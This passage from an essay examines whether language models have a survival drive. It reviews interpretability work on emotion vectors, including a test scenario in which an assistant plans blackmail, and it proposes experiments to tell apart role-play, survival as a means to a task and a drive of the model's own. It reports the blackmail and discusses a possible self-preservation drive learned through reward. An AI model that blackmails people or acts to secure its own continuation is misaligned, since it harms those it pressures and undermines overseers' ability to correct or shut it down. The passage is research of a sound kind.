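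The researchers also found no lasting emotional state that belongs to the assistant. The vectors mostly track the emotion most relevant to the upcoming text, regardless of who has it. In the office scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when the assistant planned the blackmail, but also when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. The model used nearly the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters with other names.

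The researchers tried to train a detector for emotions that a character has but isn't currently showing. It did well on the kind of dialogue used in training, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form they didn't detect, since the network can use earlier text to recompute how a character feels.

One example comes closer to a need of the model's own. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as the model generated text about having used 501,000 tokens and needing to be efficient. A token budget limits how long a model can work, whereas the energy in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation was fictional. But the researchers picked this single transcript from those where the vector was most active, and they didn't steer the model to test whether the vector changed how it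 worked. The model also needed the tokens to finish the user's task, so concern for the task would explain the reaction equally well.

### A character, a means or a drive?

Survival behaviour in a language model has three main possible explanations. The model may be playing a character who has drives, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. It may treat survival as a means to finishing its task. Or it may have acquired a drive of its own, which would affect its behaviour whatever character it played or task it was given.

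Two changes to an experiment would help to tell these apart. One is to give the model a character who doesn't mind dying. The other is to arrange that the task gets done whether or not the agent survives, for instance because a second agent will finish it. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Character doesn't mind dying | Task gets done anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | Survival behaviour stops | It continues |
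| Means to the task | It continues | It stops |
| Drive of its own | It continues | It continues |

The experiment should also avoid words like "die" and "energy", which suggest a story. Ideally, the model should stand to lose something real, such as its token budget, because a model with a survival drive might not care about a simulated agent's death, just as people who want to live still let their characters die in video games. Researchers could also look for an internal state that tracks the shortage and check whether suppressing it has the same effect with every character and task.

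The existing evidence fits the first explanation best. A model playing a character should respond to a change of story, as GPT-4o seemed to do, and use the same emotion vectors for everyone in a conversation. The poison test fits the second explanation about as well as the first. None of these studies shows that a model has a drive of its own, but none tested for one in a way that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

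A character's drives could matter as much in practice as the model's own if the model played that character all the time. But according to the abstract of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which Pihlakas and colleagues reproduce, post-training ties models only loosely to their usual helpful character. Models can drift away from it, especially in conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users, and a drive that depended on the character would probably change as they did.

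A more stable drive could come from training on rewards. If a model spent long enough in environments where running out of some resource ended its chance of further reward, training would favour protecting that resource, and the habit might carry over to other tasks. The model would then have learned the drive from the results of its own actions, as Branwen's argument about reward suggests, and not from human text. Kulveit and colleagues make a related prediction, that models will become more self-aware as the feedback loop tightens.
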